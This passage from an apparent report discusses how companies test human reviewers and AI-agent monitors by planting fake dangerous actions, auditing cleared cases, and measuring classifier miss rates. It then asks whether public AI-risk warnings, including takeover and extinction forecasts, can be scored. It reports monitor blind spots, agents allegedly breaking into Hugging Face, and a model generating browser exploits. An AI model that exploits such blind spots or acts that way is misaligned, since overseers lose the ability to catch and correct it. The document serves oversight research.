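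The note summarizes research on public warnings, where a false alarm may come once in several years. A reviewer with 400 false alerts has no time to read 400 explanations, and Indian farmers who received extra calls about forecasts answered fewer of the forecast calls. A weekly summary that groups false alerts by cause and lists the causes engineers have fixed would take less time to read and give reviewers a reason to change their minds about the monitor when it improves.

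#### Planting test cases

Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and immediately show screeners whether they caught them. Planting fake dangerous actions, suggested earlier as practice for overseers, would also measure how many dangers each overseer catches. Wolfe's search experiments give some reason to expect that practice helps, but it is an open question whether planted cases would keep overseers alert for months.

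Planting fake dangers works much better after a strict filter. In the example, adding 40 to the 408 alerts from both stages would raise the share that look truly dangerous from 2% to 11% and add 10% to the work. With the first stage alone, the company would have to plant about 1,000 to reach the same share.

Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a study of 1,053 testers to measure how people review. The study didn't test whether planting such commands regularly, with immediate feedback, makes people review better. Forty planted cases would also give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. If someone caught 20, their true rate could be from about 35% to 65%.

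Planted cases may also lead reviewers to assume that anything alarming is a test. OpenAI's on-call staff traced real warning signs to agents taking a cybersecurity test and let the test continue. A company that plants fake cases should make reviewers respond fully to every case until the system marks it as planted.

A company can also plant cases in the monitor's input to test the monitor instead of the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic didn't publish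 a new false positive rate with these results, so some of the improvement could have come from a lower threshold.

#### Auditing the silences

In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), people who reviewed disease data could not tell whether a day with few alerts was a calm day or a sign that the system was badly adjusted. (On other days they got thousands of alerts, and eventually they gave up on the alerts and inspected the data by hand.)

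In RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), the consultant Leigh Coney proposes that companies regularly take a sample of the cases their monitor cleared and have someone check them as if the monitor had not assessed them. Coney says the checkers should not be the people who handle the alerts, because people under time pressure tend to defer to the system. Coney offers no data to show that this works.

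As in the earlier examples, a random sample would rarely include a miss. Checking 1,000 of the roughly 99,600 actions that both stages cleared would give less than a 2% chance of finding one. If the check found none, up to 0.3% of the cleared actions, or about 300, could still plausibly be dangerous. A small random audit can therefore reveal that a monitor is badly broken, but it can't measure a good monitor's miss rate.

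Checking the cases on which the two stages disagree would be much more efficient. By Anthropic's figures, about 60% of the missed dangers would be among the 8,100 actions that the first stage flagged and the second released. An auditor would find one missed danger in every 7,800 of these actions, compared with one in nearly 140,000 of those that neither stage flagged. Auditors could focus on whether the user had agreed to the action, because in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The person who gave the instruction could often confirm in seconds whether they had.

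The auditors would miss some dangers too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defects, and others misread evidence of them. So an audit that finds no misses may reflect the auditors' limits as much as the monitor's quality. Planting a few known dangers among the cleared cases would show how many the auditors can find.

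## Public warnings about AI: can they be scored, and do they lose credibility?

Laboratories, researchers and forecasters now often warn that AI is dangerous, but nobody can check how accurate these warnings are by planting test cases, as a company can with its monitor. Many of the warnings lack a probability or a deadline, so even afterwards it is hard to say whether they were right. OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm if it was about that model, but like a correct, early warning if it was about language models in general. Critics say such warnings have lost the public's trust. They may be right, but nobody seems to have tested this, and concern about AI rose in the few surveys that were repeated with the same questions.

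### Why the tornado evidence carries over poorly

A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and the weather service then counts it as true or false by a fixed rule. A warning about AI may cover ten years or have no end date, and people disagree about what would count as the event. Some would say AI is already causing the harm that others expect in the future.

People will also see too few warnings of an AI takeover resolve to learn from them, whereas some households get tornado warnings every year. If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the false alarm ratio among scored extinction warnings will always be 100%, however good the forecasters are.

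Precautions make AI warnings even harder to score. Taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado, so forecasters can still check whether one occurred. But people who warn about AI usually hope to prevent the event itself. If governments slow AI development after a warning and nothing terrible happens, the warning will look false whether or not the danger was real.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of a text, and released a much smaller one. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing and abusive or fake posts. The company gave no probability or deadline for these misuses, and wrote of its decision to withhold the model that it was "not sure that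 it is the right decision today." The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people still attach to GPT-2.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. By its six-month report, it had found no malicious uses and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. It released the full version in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." Its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but this didn't show that any had done so.

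Withholding the full GPT-2 model for nine months probably doesn't explain why so little harm followed. If the delay had been preventing misuse, the misuse should have appeared once anyone could download the full version. Clark (2024), OpenAI's former policy director, says in *Import AI 375* that every misuse on the list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use so far, producing low-grade content for money, wasn't on the list.

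From the start, some researchers called the decision a publicity stunt and others called it a wise precaution, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision at the time, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models. The engineer Chip Huyen thought the staged release did little good because others could easily replicate the model, but thought it might set a useful precedent. Clark now suspects it backfired, because it provoked people into building and releasing rival versions.

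Overall, he judges that people who warn about AI have a poor record of predicting when harms will come, how widespread they will be and how severe. This is a serious criticism, and it is more credible because he helped to issue the warning. He still thinks the warning identified real dangers, so his criticism differs from the charge of crying wolf.

### Claude Opus 4 in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards in case the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the company's policy, these safeguards apply if a model passes a set level of capability, or if the company hasn't established that the model is well below that level. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. It gave no probability, and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed they weren't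 needed.

The safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related text, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Even if nobody has used Claude in a weapons attack since then, that is almost no evidence about whether the warning was right, because such attacks are very rare anyway and the safeguards might have stopped one.

Anthropic's warning about Opus 4 was about what the model could do, which testers can measure without waiting for an attack. In principle, that makes it easier to score than most AI warnings, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a later verdict on whether the model needed the safeguards.

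Critics have attacked Anthropic from opposite directions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of weakening its promises. A commenter wondered whether calling the safeguards provisional meant that the company hadn't technically broken its word. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company in October 2025 of using "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. Sacks was criticising the company's general strategy, not these safeguards in particular.

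The cost-loss rule is the best argument for the safeguards. Anthropic expected them to need only moderately more computing power and to block a legitimate question occasionally, so even a small chance of preventing a mass killing could justify them. The company also wanted to practise before the safeguards became necessary, but neither reason is evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that the company had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, not to need these safeguards. This helps Anthropic's credibility a little, because if a company warned about every model, its warnings wouldn't help people tell which ones were dangerous.

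### Warnings with a deadline, a number or both

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models from human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he means by a takeover that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

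This warning has a deadline and a fairly clear event, but "high" could mean 10% or 60%. Christiano went on to put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. That forecast has a number, but nobody will be able to score it if governments slow development.

A week later, in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked him about the risk of a takeover in the coming year. Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. This is compatible with the coin flip, even though a steady risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years. The coin flip assumes that developers move at full speed, and Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

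In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha objected that this was a subjective probability with no calculation anyone could check, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026).

| Warning | Deadline | Stated chance | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
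| GPT-2, 2019 | None | None | Several kinds of misuse, on no stated scale |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | None | None | Model passes a set level of capability |
| Christiano's opening statement | November 2029 | "High" | AI takeover |
| Christiano's interview | November 2027 | About 10% | AI takeover |
| Christiano's interview | November 2027 | About a third, if development doesn't slow | AI much better than humans at almost everything |
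| Hubinger | September 2036 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans |

Forecasters often score a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A lower score is better. If there is no takeover by November 2027, Christiano's 10% forecast will score 0.01 and a sceptic's 1% forecast will score 0.0001. If there is one, the scores will be 0.81 and 0.98. So even if 10% is the right probability, the sceptic has a 90% chance of getting the better score. Only an average over many forecasts can show who is better calibrated.

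The fifth forecast in the table is therefore more useful for judging Christiano than his forecasts of a takeover. It has a substantial chance of turning out either true or false, and people would probably still be alive to score it. A record of many such forecasts would show whether he judges the speed of AI progress well, but not whether he is right about takeover, since someone can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about the harm, as Clark thinks he was.

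News reports can also make a warning sound more certain than it was. The subtitle of Wells's article attributes to a top researcher the claim that "AI will probably kill most of us". In the quoted remarks, Christiano called a takeover a high risk and said many deaths were reasonably likely if one happened. If 2029 passes without a catastrophe, people who remember the subtitle will think he was more wrong than he was.

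### Are they crying wolf?

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, writes that technology leaders have warned of imminent dangers for years and that none has occurred. He complains that they offer round numbers without evidence, that journalists repeat the numbers, and that the public no longer knows what to believe. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings also advertise how powerful the technology is. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is already causing harm but thinks that constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse.

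Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the warnings can't be a sales trick, because experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that many people who give these warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right, since sincere experts can share a mistake.

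The two sides also disagree about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first withheld because of its hacking ability. Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* treats the model's later release with guardrails as a repeat of the GPT-2 episode. But Anthropic had said from the start that it would release such models once it had suitable safeguards, so the release doesn't show that the warning was false. Anthropic also gave much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. The Decoder reports that in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, compared with two for the previous model. The programmer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but that he expected the caution was justified in this case.

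If a warning gives an event a 10% chance of happening within a year, a year without it is only weak evidence against the warning, just as a dry day is weak evidence against a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. An uneventful year is only 1.1 times as likely if the risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 10%.

This defence gets weaker if people keep repeating the warning. If someone gives a 10% chance of disaster every year for ten years, and each year is quiet, the odds that the annual risk was 1% rather than 10% rise by a factor of about 2.6. That should make people noticeably more sceptical of the forecaster, but it falls far short of showing that the danger is imaginary. Jones is also right that the absence of a disaster can't confirm a low-probability warning, so a forecaster who says 10% still has to give reasons for choosing it over 1%.

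An old warning shouldn't be counted as a failure before its deadline has passed. Hubinger's forecast runs until 2036, and Christiano's run until 2027 and 2029. A warning without a deadline can't be proved wrong, which protects the person who gave it but gives everyone else less reason to take it seriously.

### Has the public stopped listening?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether repeated warnings about AI make people less responsive to the next one. The closest studies looked at single messages or a single event.

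*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that in the few public surveys that repeated the same questions, concern about AI's risks seems to have risen over several years. This is evidence against a cry-wolf effect strong enough to outweigh all other influences on concern. But AI also became far more capable and more common in those years, which could have raised concern even if people trusted the warnings less.

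In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none did and two lowered theirs.

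Experts may have changed their estimates less because they had already heard the arguments. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave estimates similar to those of newcomers, so their answers showed no sign of fatigue from years of warnings. But people tired of the warnings probably would not have attended. Soares also gave the talk, which was based on his own book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

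The source of a warning and the evidence behind it may matter more than how often people have heard it. In focus groups in July 2026, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In August the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and reported that the new message was much more persuasive. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in. This fits the hurricane experiments, in which people became more cautious when they learned how close earlier storms had come to causing harm. But the Engagious researchers also changed other parts of the script, and their summary includes no numbers.

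Extinction warnings may also be unpersuasive even the first time people hear them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. A weak response to an extinction warning therefore doesn't show that earlier false alarms have made people cynical.

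To test for a cry-wolf effect, researchers could remind a random half of a sample about the earlier warnings over GPT-2, then show everyone the same new warning. They should ask whether people support specific precautions as well as how worried they are, because participants in the July focus groups supported six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe.
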